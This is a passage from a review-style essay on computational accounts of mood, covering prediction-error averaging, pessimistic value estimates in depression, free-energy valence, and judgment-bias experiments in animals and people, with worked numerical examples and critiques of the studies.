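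Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, propose that depressed mood expresses value estimates like these. They build on Bennett and Niv's earlier suggestion that depressed people learn relatively less from good surprises, and explain how this could happen in the brain. In distributional reinforcement learning, which comes from artificial intelligence research, a learner keeps many value estimates for the same situation. Estimates that respond more to good surprises become optimistic, while those that respond more to bad surprises become pessimistic. Together they represent the whole range of possible rewards. Recordings from dopamine neurons suggest that the brain may do something similar.

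Suppose a learner has five such estimates for the bet on $1, and the learning rate for good surprises makes up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the sum of each estimate's two learning rates. The estimates will settle at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which average zero. If the two most optimistic are removed, the other three average −0.4, so the learner as a whole becomes pessimistic although none of the remaining estimates has changed. It should also avoid risk. For an even gamble between $1 and nothing, the remaining estimates would average 30 cents, so the learner would prefer a certain 50 cents.

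There is evidence for several parts of this theory. In rodents, long periods of mild stress silence some dopamine neurons while leaving the others firing much as before. Many studies have found weaker learning from good outcomes in depressed people, and some have found stronger learning from bad ones. But nobody has shown that stress mainly silences the optimistic neurons. Botvinick and colleagues call this claim the most speculative part of their proposal, and they present simulations but no new data. Recording from dopamine neurons in stressed rodents would test the claim directly, by showing whether optimistic ones are missing. Botvinick and colleagues also admit that the findings on learning and risk in depression are inconsistent.

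The step from low value estimates to low mood is a bigger problem. Botvinick and colleagues support it with the happiness equation, in which expected value has a positive weight. But a person who expects −$0.33 from a bet that averages zero will receive an average of $0.33 more than they expect. If the person's own estimate replaces the expected value in the equation, then with the invented weights used earlier (4 for expected value and 7 for errors), each trial adds an average of 4 × (−0.33) + 7 × 0.33 ≈ 1 point of happiness. An accurate learner gains nothing on average, so the equation predicts that the pessimist will be slightly happier.

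Eldar and colleagues link persistent low mood to the opposite bias, too little learning from bad surprises. To decide between the two theories, a study would need to measure people's mood and estimate the same people's learning rates for good and bad surprises separately. Blain and Rutledge found no relationship between depressive symptoms and learning, but they estimated only one learning rate for both kinds of surprise.

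Researchers probably can't detect such a bias from mood ratings alone. Carrillo and colleagues simulated participants whose mood reacted unequally to good and bad outcomes. Standard methods for identifying the model that produced the ratings consistently chose a simpler one without the inequality. The simulated difference was in how outcomes affect mood, not in how people learn from them, but the result shows that an analysis of mood can easily miss a real asymmetry. Carrillo and colleagues suggest measuring it from people's choices between mixed gambles.

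### Becoming better at predicting

All of these accounts depend on rewards. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence by how well an individual is predicting whatever it senses. Free energy is, roughly, a measure of how badly the individual's model of the world fits its sensations. Valence is the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −(change in free energy ÷ time taken)

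In the simplest case, free energy rises with the square of the prediction error. Suppose a rat has learned to expect 10 units of sucrose and starts finding only 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, its errors on the next three visits are −6, −3 and −1.5. A running average of these errors stays negative throughout. The squared errors are 36, 9 and 2.25, so free energy jumps on the first visit and falls on the next two. On the free-energy account, the first visit should feel bad and the next two good, because the rat is getting used to the smaller amount.

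In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence adjusts the learning rate. When sensations increasingly violate expectations, negative valence raises the rate so that the individual can adapt faster. Positive valence lowers it. In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Hesp and colleagues propose a related model in which valence depends on changes in an agent's confidence that its way of choosing actions is working. They simulated an animal that learns which arm of a T-shaped maze holds food and then has to relearn when the food moves. Because valence in this model depends on confidence about action, it need not improve when an agent gets better at predicting a hopeless situation.

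Supporters of the first version can also answer the case of the disappointed rat. In this framework, preferences are a kind of expectation. An animal built to expect enough food will keep having a prediction error while it is hungry, however well it predicts its next meal. But this reply makes the account harder to test, because researchers must decide which expectations are fixed preferences and which can change with experience. Without independent evidence for that division, they could explain almost any result.

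The car races offer some indirect support. People were happier in the stable version, where they could predict better, than in the volatile one (55 against 50 out of 100), and the difference was larger in people with more depressive symptoms. However, participants also made better choices in the stable version (82% correct, against 73%), and those whose choices worsened more in the volatile version tended to lose more happiness. The races also compare how predictable each version was overall, while the theory is about the speed of improvement.

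### Why mood falls when little happens

People's moods tend to decline during experiments even when nothing bad happens. Jangraw and colleagues (2023), in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, found this in 19 groups totaling 28,482 adults and adolescents. After about seven minutes of rest, mood had fallen by 13.8%. People also gambled less after a rest period, so the change affected their behavior as well as their mood ratings.

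Part of the decline may be a loss of arousal. *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* reports that ratings of both excitement and stress fell during the task, and interprets this as a change in arousal rather than in positive mood. *Resting-state memory consolidation in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that people were sleepier and had much lower positive mood after rest than after active wakefulness, while negative mood did not differ. A scale from unhappy to happy can't distinguish calm boredom from distress.

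A plain average of prediction errors doesn't easily explain the decline in mood during rest. If nothing happens and people expect nothing, errors are zero and mood should return to its baseline. People who had hoped for something more interesting would be disappointed at first, but they should get used to the boredom and recover. Probability errors and the weight of early events don't explain the decline either, since rest provides no outcomes to learn from or average.

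The advantage account can explain why rest lowers mood if people compare resting with what they could be doing elsewhere. In that case, rest should lower mood less when the alternatives are unattractive. An account based on value estimates can also explain the decline, because people gradually learn how little the session has to offer, and their mood should level off once they have learned this. Joffily and Coricelli's account seems to predict that mood will rise during rest, since a blank screen quickly becomes easy to predict. It can explain the decline only if people have a lasting preference for stimulation.

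Carrillo and colleagues describe another model that fits the decline more naturally, in which mood is a running average of reward minus cost, including time and effort. If each minute of waiting costs 1 and brings nothing, mood will drift toward −1 and stay there. But this explanation assumes that waiting is costly, which is close to assuming the result. Researchers could test it by measuring what people would pay to stop waiting and checking whether those who would pay more show a steeper decline.

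The decline in mood over time also affects tests of all the other accounts. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, a straight line over time described mood at least as well as the best outcome model for 46% of the lottery participants and about 30% of those in the other two tasks. A model without a term for time may appear to explain a decline that would have happened anyway.

| Quantity that mood adds up or follows | Distinctive prediction | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
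|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of recent actions | A win can lower mood if the alternative paid more | Unifies known effects of missed alternatives and unusual choices | Luck changes mood even without a choice |
| Errors about the chance of winning | Prize size has little effect on happiness | Better fit than reward errors in 75 people | Counting wins and losses fits about as well |
| Outcomes, with more weight on early ones | A good start has a lasting effect | Better predictions in several gambling tasks | Recent outcomes still count through the error term |
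| Value estimates biased by bad surprises | Depressed people underestimate variable rewards and avoid risk | Some studies of learning and dopamine in depression | Pessimists should get more good surprises |
| Speed of improvement in prediction | Mood improves as bad conditions become predictable | People were happier when odds were stable | Preferences can explain away most exceptions |
| Reward minus cost | Unrewarded waiting lowers mood | The decline during rest | Nobody measured the cost of waiting separately |

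## Whether good mood means high expectations or outcomes that exceed them

Suppose two animals each make ten foraging trips a day. Animal A has always found food on 8 of them, so it expects 8 again tomorrow. Animal B used to find food on only 2, but today it found food on 4.

Iigaya, Jolivald and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Bias in Ambiguity Judgements*, treat moods as prior expectations about future rewards and punishments. On that view, A is in the better mood and should be more optimistic, because it gives each trip an 80% chance of success. B, with a learning rate of 0.5, has raised its expectation from 2 successful trips in 10 to 3, or 30%. Suppose both animals use these figures as their priors that an ambiguous cue means food rather than danger, and that approaching gains 1 if it means food and loses 3 if it means danger. The approach rule requires a probability of food above 75%,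 so A should approach and B should withdraw.

If mood is a running average of prediction errors, B is in the better mood. A gets exactly what it expects, so its errors and mood are zero. B's error today is +2, which raises its mood to 0.8 at a mood learning rate of 0.4. If B keeps finding food on 4 trips a day, its mood peaks at 0.88 on the second day, then falls to 0.37 by the fifth and 0.04 by the tenth. The two animals end up in the same neutral mood, although A finds twice as much food.

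With a single learning rate, this kind of mood can stay above zero indefinitely only if the rewards keep growing. Each error changes the expectation by the error times the learning rate, so the errors add up to the total change in expectation divided by the learning rate. B's errors will add up to (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4, however long it lives on 4 trips a day. If the number of trips then fell back to 2, the errors on the way down would add up to −4.

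This oddly implies that a captive animal would be in no better mood during lasting plenty than during lasting hardship. But Mendl and Paul point to ample evidence that repeated stress produces depression-like states in people and animals. The running average can explain persistent low mood only with some addition, such as unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises. Neville and colleagues think that unexpectedly good situations might put animals into a positive state without drugs. If so, experimenters would need to test the animals before they got used to the improvement.

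A could make more optimistic choices than B despite being in a worse mood. In the momentum equations, mood acts as a bonus added to the next reward, so a mood of 0.8 would make 4 successful trips seem like 4.8, still far below the 8 that A expects. A judgment-bias test would then rank the two animals' moods in the wrong order.

### Combining expectation and surprise

Mood might depend on both quantities, as momentary happiness does in the equation fitted to gamblers. Suppose mood is the current expectation plus 8 times the running average of errors. A's mood is then 8 every day, and B's changes as follows:

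| Day | B's expectation | B's average error | B's mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.73 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 4.3 |

B is in the better mood for four days and in the worse mood after that. This prediction seems more believable than that of either account alone, but it depends on the weight given to surprise. With a weight of 5 instead of 8, B would never overtake A. A combined account can therefore fit either result, unless researchers estimate the weight in one situation and use it to predict mood in another.

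A combined mood would also make a poor prior. B's mood on the second day is 10.5, and if B used that as its expectation, it would expect more successful trips than it makes. Surprise can help correct an expectation that lags behind rising rewards, but it can't replace the expectation.

Mendl and Paul combine the two differently. In their account, short-term successes and failures build up into a mood, which then acts as a prior. They describe a rat that has recently had little to eat and met many predators, and now hears a rustle in the grass that could be prey or a predator. The sound resembles several situations the rat remembers, and its bad mood makes it more likely to recall ambiguous situations it met in a similar mood, most of which ended badly. The rat compares what approaching, avoiding and ignoring the sound led to on those occasions and picks the action with the best remembered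 result, probably avoiding. The outcome, judged partly against the rat's prediction, then updates the remembered value of that action and slightly shifts the rat's mood.

Mendl and Paul's scheme has no equations and doesn't specify how much an expected reward contributes to mood compared with a surprising one, so it makes no firm prediction about A and B. They note that no study had systematically varied the order and timing of rewards and punishments before a judgment-bias test. Under their scheme, B's good mood might have little effect on its choices, because they expect a mood to influence choices more the longer the animal has been in it, and B's mood has only just improved.

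### Looking for surprises in 95 studies

Raoult, Moser and Gygax (2017), in *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch*, tested the running-average account on 162 independent judgment-bias tests from 95 studies by other researchers. If mood averages prediction errors, treatments should change it most when they repeatedly give the animals something better or worse than they are used to.

They scored a treatment as a negative mismatch if it made familiar conditions worse, for example by removing perches, crowding the animals or handling them roughly. They scored it as a positive mismatch if it made conditions better, for example by tickling rats or giving animals more space. The change had to happen at least twice or last several days, but a drug could count as imitating such a change. A test succeeded if it showed the bias the original researchers had predicted.

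Mismatch did not predict success. Among tests without surprises in the testing procedure, the success rate was around 20% higher when the treatment involved no mismatch, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Raoult and colleagues then removed 24 tests that involved long-term conditions, such as inherited depression-like behavior or a history of poor welfare. Any surprise in those cases might have worn off long before, so removing them should have made the predicted effect of mismatch easier to detect. Instead, the difference in favor of treatments without mismatch became clearer (p = 0.026). Raoult and colleagues warn that this could be a chance result of running an additional analysis.

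The evidence against the running average is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only 18 of the 162 tests had no mismatch. The scoring was also coarse: a mild change repeated twice counted the same as weeks of severe stress. Sixteen studies improved conditions for one group and worsened them for another, but Raoult and colleagues scored these as negative only. They could not account for how long before the test the change happened, although the effect of a surprise should fade. A test counted as a success if the predicted bias reached p ≤ 0.05 at any one of the ambiguous cues. With three independent cues, chance alone would produce a significant difference in one direction or the other about 14% of the time.

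A bigger problem is that most of these treatments can't separate the two accounts. Moving an animal to worse conditions both disappoints it and lowers its expectations, so both accounts predict a pessimistic bias. The accounts differ on treatments that involve no mismatch between outcomes and expectations, where the running average predicts no change in mood. These treatments produced the predicted bias at least as often as the others, which slightly favors the expectation account, but 18 assorted tests are weak evidence.

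A better experiment would give one group of animals 8 treats a day and another group 2, then switch both to 5. With the same learning rates as before, the first group would expect 6.5 after the first day and have a mood of −1.2, while the second would expect 3.5 and have a mood of +1.2. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about animals now living in identical conditions. The treats would have to be small additions to a full diet, because otherwise the groups would also differ in hunger.

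### Surprises during the test

Raoult and colleagues found a much stronger pattern for surprises during testing, which they could examine only in tests that followed a negative treatment. In seven of these, testing was worse than the animals expected. For example, some animals learned that responding to the ambiguous cues was never rewarded, and stopped responding. In six others, testing was better than expected, usually because it gave the animals relief from the treatment. The predicted pessimism was least common in these six, and some of the animals became more optimistic (p = 0.00007 for the overall effect of surprises).

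That p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The numbers are small, and the researchers took their criteria from studies that had already emphasized such effects. At least one of those studies had used the effect to explain an unexpected result. The scorer who developed the criteria had also read the full publications, while a second scorer read only the methods and did not know the hypothesis. The two agreed completely after filling in missing information and correcting oversights, but their agreement does not remove the circularity because both used the same criteria.

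The clearest case is a 2010 experiment on sheep by Doyle and colleagues. The experimenters restrained and isolated some sheep, then released them and gave them a judgment-bias test. These sheep responded more optimistically to ambiguous cues than sheep that had not been restrained. Three other studies, including one on horses and one on Japanese quail, had similar results.

One explanation is that release put the sheep in a good mood. Suppose ordinary conditions are worth 5 to a sheep and restraint is worth 0, with the same learning rates as before. After five periods of restraint, the sheep expects only 0.16 and its mood is −0.93. Release then produces a prediction error of 4.84, which raises its mood to +1.38. After a single period of restraint, the sheep still expects 2.5 and its mood is −2, so release at first raises its mood only to −0.2. On the running-average account, release should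 therefore produce optimism most readily in sheep that have got used to restraint. Experimenters could test this by varying the length of restraint.

The other explanation is that the harsh treatment made the sheep more willing to take risks, regardless of their mood. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right. A simple prior fits the result badly, because restraint should have taught the sheep to expect worse outcomes. They might have learned that restraint didn't affect what happened in the test, but then they should have responded like the other sheep, not more optimistically.

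### Sucrose and air puffs

*Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* (Neville, King and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar reversal in 14 rats. In the test, a rat kept its nose in a trough for two seconds if it heard a tone that meant sucrose, and withdrew if the tone meant a puff of air. Before each session, it spent time in a different box, where it received many or few of one of four things: sucrose pellets, air puffs, recordings of rat calls associated with good situations, or recordings of calls associated with bad ones. Each rat experienced all eight combinations.

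The rats were more cautious after sucrose than after air puffs (p = 0.021). If they had carried their expectations from one box to the other, sucrose should have made them more optimistic. The recorded calls made no detectable difference. In a separate task, the rats pressed a lever for sucrose slightly more often after unpleasant treatments than after pleasant ones (an average of 167 presses against 159, p = 0.026).

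Fullness is an unlikely explanation. A rat could receive at most 36 pellets in the treatment and test combined, but the same rats had eaten about 48 in a 15-minute training session. Those given sucrose beforehand were also no slower to start a new trial after eating a pellet.

Neville and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Unpleasant experiences may have made sucrose more valuable to the rats. Or the rats may have felt something like relief when they left the box with the air puffs, and something like disappointment when they left the one with the sucrose. The second explanation agrees with the running average, but the researchers proposed it only after getting the opposite of the result they had predicted. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues in which, according to Mendl and Paul, rats that had received frequent rewards in the 15 minutes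 before the test were more optimistic than rats that had received few. If leaving a richer situation disappoints rats, the frequently rewarded ones should have been less optimistic.

Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by continuing the treatment, such as bright light or a drug, during the test, or by testing animals in their home cages, so that the animals have no change of surroundings to be relieved or disappointed by. But the animals still receive rewards and punishments during the test, and these may affect their next choices. In the 2020 experiment, the rats tended to be more cautious when the previous trial had gone well. This effect was not significant in the simpler analysis (p = 0.082), but it was in a computational model fitted to the same choices (p < 0.001). It might have little to do with mood, since Neville and colleagues suggest that the rats could have been comparing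 each tone with the last one.

### Earnings, surprises and caution in people

Neville, Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect*, gave 39 students a version of the same task. On each trial, a student held down a key while watching a cloud of dots that drifted left or right, often too faintly to be sure which. Holding the key for two seconds won money if the dots were moving in the favorable direction and lost money if they weren't. Releasing it early neither won nor lost money. For some students the possible win varied between £0.87 and £19.16 while the possible loss stayed at £10, and for the others it was the other way round. The students received only a fraction of these amounts. They did 180 trials and rated their mood after every ten.

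The researchers used a model to calculate each student's recent prediction errors and average earning rate, a running average of past winnings and losses that gives more weight to recent trials. They had expected a good run to improve mood and make people bolder. They found something different:

| | Choices | Reported mood |
|---|---|---|
| Recent prediction errors | No detectable effect | Better after good surprises (p < 0.001) |
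| Average earning rate | More cautious when it was high (p < 0.001) | No detectable effect (p = 0.106) |
| Latest outcome | More cautious after a good one (p < 0.001) | No detectable effect |

The students' reported mood followed surprises, as the running-average account predicts. But they took more risks when they had been earning less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if good outcomes had made them more hopeful. Of the two animals, B would report the better mood and take more risks, but it would take those risks because it had earned less rather than because of its mood.

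The dots moved in each direction equally often throughout, so this experiment isn't a fair test of whether mood can be a useful prior. Winning gave students no reason to think the next trial was more likely to be favorable, and a well-informed student's prior should have stayed at 50%. Something other than an accurate expectation must therefore have made successful students more cautious.

Mood and choice are also less clearly separated than they appear in the table. The latest outcome is part of the latest prediction error, so the two were too closely correlated for the researchers to include both in one model. They compared separate models and kept the one that fitted better. They did the same with the average earning rate and the number of trials completed, so some of the apparent effect of earnings could reflect students becoming more cautious as the session went on. The effect of the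 latest outcome on choice is less certain than that of the average earning rate, because the model without the latest outcome scored better on one of the two standard measures for comparing models.

Neville and colleagues suggest that people who have been doing badly may take more risks because they have little to lose, like the starving animal that approaches a possible predator. The payment scheme may have given students who were behind an extra reason to gamble, since it doubled the bonuses of the three highest earners. Alternatively, people in a good mood may avoid risks to protect it. Students who reported better moods over the whole session tended to be more cautious (p = 0.060). But good surprises improved mood without making students detectably more cautious, so the wish to protect a good mood doesn't easily explain why high earnings made them more cautious.

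### Whether time was too valuable to spend waiting

The average earning rate also measures what time is worth, because someone who usually earns £1.50 a second gives up that much for every second spent on something else. Suppose holding the key has an expected value of £1, and releasing it would let a student start the next trial one second sooner. A student who usually earns 50 pence a second should keep holding, because the second saved is worth less than the gamble, but one who earns £1.50 a second should let go. The higher-earning student would look more cautious, but only because their time is worth more.

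This can't explain the students' behavior if they understood the task, because releasing the key saved no time. The dots stayed on the screen for the full two seconds whatever the student did. Perhaps people have a general habit of moving on quickly when things are going well, even when it gains them nothing, but the experiment provides no evidence for that.

Saving time could matter more for the rats, which started each trial themselves and may have been able to start the next one sooner by withdrawing early. Experimenters could test this by reversing the two responses, so that the animal withdraws to gamble and waits to play safe. High earnings should then lead animals to gamble more if they make them impatient, but to wait if they make them cautious.

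## Which part of a decision mood changes

The students who took fewer risks after earning more may have done so for several reasons, and researchers can't tell which from their choices alone. Every judgment-bias test has this problem. An animal may respond optimistically because it thinks the good outcome is more likely (a higher prior), because it minds the bad outcome less (a lower loss weight), because the cue looks or sounds different to it, or because it gathers evidence differently. To find out which of these factors mood affects, researchers vary the stakes as well as the cues, and fit models to people's choices and response times.

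### Expectation and loss weight

Iigaya and colleagues designed a test in which the stakes change on every trial. A striped patch appears on a screen for a quarter of a second, leaning slightly left or right. Pressing the risky key wins money if the patch leans one way and loses money if it leans the other. Pressing the safe key does neither.

Their model assumes that people see the tilt imperfectly. Let x be how far the patch seems to lean toward the winning side, and σ the standard deviation of the random noise in what people see. Someone who considers all tilts equally likely beforehand should conclude:

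probability of the winning side = Φ(x / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A patch that looks upright gives Φ(0) = 0.5, and one that seems to lean toward the winning side by one unit of noise gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. The person should press the risky key if:

win × Φ(x / σ) > loss weight × loss × [1 − Φ(x / σ)]

Suppose the noise is 1 and the stakes are equal. With a loss weight of 1, the criterion is 0, so the person should take the risk whenever the patch seems to lean even slightly toward the winning side. With a loss weight of 2, the person should take the risk only if the probability of winning is above two thirds, which moves the criterion to 0.43.

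A gloomier expectation can have the same effect. If someone with a loss weight of 1 thinks beforehand that only one patch in three leans toward the winning side, the prior odds of a loss are 2 to 1. What the person sees must then favor the winning side by more than 2 to 1, which again requires x to be above 0.43.

If a prior changes only how likely each side is, and not which tilts the person expects on that side, the full rule is:

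press the risky key if Φ(x / σ) / [1 − Φ(x / σ)] > (prior odds of a loss × loss weight) × (loss ÷ win)

The prior odds and the loss weight appear only as a product. That product is 2 for someone with an even prior and a loss weight of 2, for someone with a prior of one third and a loss weight of 1, and for an optimist who hates losing, with a prior of 0.6 and a loss weight of 3. If the stakes change to a win of 80p and a loss of 20p, the right-hand side falls to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and all three people take the risk when x is above −0.43. They also make the same choices as each other at any other stakes. Varying the stakes therefore lets an experimenter measure the product, but not the prior and the loss weight separately.

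Changes in perception are easier to recognize. Doubling the noise would move all three people's criterion from 0.43 to 0.86 when the stakes are equal, but it would also make their responses to clearly tilted patches less consistent.

### How to tell them apart

One solution is to remove the losses. If people earn 50p for naming the tilt correctly, whichever way the patch leans, the loss weight has nothing to act on. The person with a prior of one third still has a criterion of 0.43, while the person with an even prior and a loss weight of 2 goes back to 0. Bets on a coin toss would do the reverse. Someone with a loss weight of 2 would refuse to risk 50p unless the possible win was more than £1, while someone who was only pessimistic about patches would accept anything above 50p. (If low mood makes people pessimistic about coins too, the experimenter is back where they started.)

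Experimenters could also vary the base rate, for example by making 80% of the patches lean toward the winning side. Anyone who learns and accepts this has prior odds of 1 to 4 for a loss, so dividing the measured product by 0.25 gives the loss weight. This method fails if a person in a low mood learns that the figure is 80% but behaves as if it were 60%.

It therefore makes sense to ask people directly how likely they think a win is. For an upright patch, the pessimist should say one third and the person who only dislikes losses should say one half. Reported probabilities have their own biases, but they add information that choices can't provide. Answers to such questions are why the slot-machine and quiz experiments on mood favor a change in value over a change in expectation.

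### The pleasant room and the bare room

Iigaya and colleagues tested 48 people from the University of Bristol community. Half did the task in a room with daffodils and pictures of flowers, and received a bag of sweets before starting. The other half sat in a bare room and received their sweets at the end. Neither group knew about the other's room. Each person completed 70 trials with fixed stakes of 50p, practised briefly with changing stakes, and then completed 250 trials in which the possible win and the possible loss each varied between 0 and 100p. In 70% of those 250 trials, the patch was so close to upright that people in a pilot study couldn't classify it better than chance.

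The rooms had little effect on reported mood. Mood ratings on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant didn't differ between the two rooms. Negative feelings declined in both groups, perhaps a little more in the pleasant room (p = 0.081). People in the pleasant room came to feel more activated, while the others didn't (p = 0.025).

In the 250 trials with varied stakes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they pressed the risky key. The researchers then fitted the model with an added lapse rate, for trials on which people pressed a key at random, and an added fixed bias, which moves the criterion by the same distance whatever the stakes. People in the bare room had a stronger fixed bias toward the safe key (p = 0.0079), which looks pessimistic. But they also gave more weight to wins relative to losses than people in the pleasant room did (p = 0.018), which should make them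 bolder.

The paper describes losses as counting more than wins, but says the loss weight is below 1. It defines the loss weight as sensitivity to losses divided by sensitivity to wins, so a value below 1 means that losses counted less. If that inequality is right and the description wrong, people in the bare room cared more about losses than the other participants did, not less. Both effects would then have pushed them toward the safe key, and they should have pressed it noticeably more often. They didn't, so the description is probably right and the inequality a mistake, perhaps because the paper plots the parameters on a transformed scale.

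Iigaya and colleagues suggest that a mildly negative mood may act as a prior that bad outcomes are likely, which would explain the bias toward the safe key. They suggest it may also make rewards more valuable, because winning something could improve the mood.

The first half of this explanation doesn't follow easily from their model. The model gives everyone an even prior, so if people in the bare room had expected more losses, their fitted loss weight should have been higher, but it was lower. A fixed bias could instead come from a habit of pressing the safe key, or from patches looking more tilted toward the losing side than they were. It would also arise if people expected the tilts to follow a bell curve centered slightly toward the losing side, because that prior would move their criterion by the same distance at all stakes. But it would be odd for a bare room to make people expect different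 patch angles.

The fixed bias and the loss weight are also hard to separate in practice. With noise of 1, doubling the loss weight moves the criterion by nearly the same distance whatever the stakes:

| Stakes | Criterion with a loss weight of 1 | Criterion with a loss weight of 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 90p or lose 10p | −1.28 | −0.91 | 0.37 |
| Win 50p or lose 50p | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
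| Win 10p or lose 90p | 1.28 | 1.62 | 0.34 |

A fixed bias of 0.38 toward the safe key would come within about 0.05 of all three differences. If the fitting procedure underestimates the loss weight, it can therefore compensate by overestimating the safe bias. This would produce what the researchers found in the bare room, which was a lower loss weight, a stronger safe bias and much the same choices.

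Model comparison favored separate parameters for the two rooms, so the groups probably differed in some way. The p-values for particular parameters are less convincing, because fitting the groups separately pulls each person's estimates toward the average of their own group, which exaggerates the gap between groups. In the session with fixed stakes, for example, people in the pleasant room seemed to see the patches less accurately. This difference in noise had p < 0.0001 when the researchers fitted the groups separately and p = 0.052 when they fitted everyone together. The difference wasn't significant in the session with varied stakes.

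Neville and colleagues compare this result with the rats that received sucrose or air puffs before a judgment-bias test. A similar model showed that rats gave rewards more weight after air puffs, as people did in the bare room, but unlike the people, the rats were biased toward the risky response. Neville and colleagues argue that opposing effects on probability and value could cancel out, which might explain why some experiments find no effect of mood. That is possible, but if each process can push choices in either direction, the theory can fit any result unless it predicts the direction of each effect in advance.

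### A smaller smile

Researchers can also look for a change in value by studying facial muscles. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, recruited 136 students and showed some a four-minute film clip in which a mother has to choose which of her two children to save after an earthquake. A second group watched experts repairing museum pieces, as did a third group, who already had raised depression scores.

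The students had learned that one tone meant they could win one yuan and another meant they could lose one. When they heard tones in between, those who had watched the sad clip were more likely than the neutral group to judge that the tone meant a loss. Their bias was about as large as that of the students with depressive symptoms. Electrodes on the face also recorded a weaker response to the tones in the muscle used for smiling after the sad clip, and this weaker response was associated with the negative bias.

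Lin and colleagues conclude that sadness may make cues less pleasant, and that people then use this feeling to judge what an ambiguous cue means. But someone who expects to lose money also has less reason to smile, so a weaker smile at an ambiguous tone could come from a lower prior probability of winning. The tone that always meant a win is more informative, because everyone who passed the training knew what it meant. If sad students smiled less at that tone, a change in value would be the better explanation.

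### Choosing between a large and a small reward

In several newer tasks, participants cannot lose money. *Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans* (Aylward, Hales and colleagues, 2019) describes one adapted from a test for rats. People hear a high or a low tone and press the matching key. A correct answer wins £4 for one tone and £1 for the other. A wrong answer wins nothing and causes a delay of about three seconds. The experimenters then add a tone halfway between the two and count pressing the £4 key for it as the optimistic response.

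The £4 key and the £1 key are each the correct answer to the middle tone half the time. Always pressing the £4 key at that tone would therefore win an average of £2 per trial, while pressing each key half the time would win £1.25. Aylward and colleagues nevertheless describe the even split as optimal, which makes sense only for someone who is trying to identify the tone. The instructions encouraged both approaches by telling people to maximize their earnings and also to press the key for the closest tone.

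Expectation and value are therefore mixed here too. To maximize reward, a person should multiply the prior odds that the £4 key is correct by how many times better £4 seems than £1, then weigh the product against the evidence from the tone. If £4 seems four times as good and the prior probability that the £4 key is correct is one third (odds of 0.5), the product is 4 × 0.5 = 2. It is also 2 for someone who starts out thinking the keys equally likely and finds £4 twice as good as £1. Depression often reduces interest in rewards, so fewer presses of the £4 key needn't mean lower expectations.

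Aylward and colleagues gave the task to 30 unmedicated people with symptoms of a mood or anxiety disorder and 47 people without symptoms. Both groups classified more than 93% of the clear tones correctly. At the middle tone, people with symptoms pressed the £4 key 42% of the time, compared with 53% of the time for people without symptoms (p = 0.003).

The relationship was much weaker in larger samples from the general population. In *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias*, Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) tested 990 people on an online version with tilted lines. Depression scores had a correlation of −0.13 with optimistic responses, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in responses. People with severe symptoms differed from people with almost none by 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the difference in the earlier study.

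People with higher scores on a short intelligence test also made more optimistic responses. Perhaps some of them had worked out that the £4 key paid better when they couldn't tell which answer was correct. In that case, the task partly measures how well people understand the payoffs.

*The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Davidson, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 516 people in Britain who saw striped patches like those in the two-room experiment. The clear patches leaned by 3.2 degrees and the ambiguous ones by only 0.05. People did 120 trials with the larger reward on one side and 120 with it on the other, so that a preference for one key would not look like optimism. They then filled in questionnaires about their anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks, a period better suited to mood than a single session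 of up to an hour in a decorated room. The £4 and £1 rewards were only points toward a chance of a £10 bonus.

On average, people made the optimistic response to 60% of the ambiguous patches. People with higher anxiety scores (p = 0.015) or higher depression scores (p = 0.019) made fewer optimistic responses, but the effects were very small. Each additional point on the 21-point anxiety scale was associated with a decrease of about 0.3 percentage points, so the most anxious people should differ from the least anxious by about 6 percentage points, compared with a difference of 7 between men and women. Anxiety and depression scores were so closely correlated (r = 0.81) that the researchers couldn't tell which mattered, and neither was significant when both were in the same model.

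The team registered its predictions and main analyses in advance, and the result agrees with the earlier studies, so the association is probably real. Its cause is less certain because everyone did the task before the questionnaires, and doing badly might have made some people report feeling worse.

### Start point or drift rate

Response times can help distinguish expectations people bring to a cue from biases that arise while they judge it. In the drift-diffusion model, a bias that exists before the cue should move the start point of the evidence tally closer to one threshold, while one that arises during the decision should change the drift rate.

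Suppose two animals are watching a shape that may be prey or a predator. As in the earlier example, each glimpse moves the tally up or down by one step, and the thresholds are six steps apart. Both animals approach two thirds of the time, but for different reasons. One starts four steps above the threshold for withdrawing and two below the threshold for approaching, and treats half of its glimpses as signs of prey. The other starts midway between the thresholds but treats about 56% of its glimpses as signs of prey.

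| | Glimpses before approaching | Glimpses before withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Biased start point | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Biased drift rate | 8.7 | 8.7 |

A start point biased toward approach makes the animal respond faster when it approaches than when it withdraws. A biased drift rate makes one response more common without making it faster. Someone who recorded only the animals' choices couldn't tell the two biases apart.

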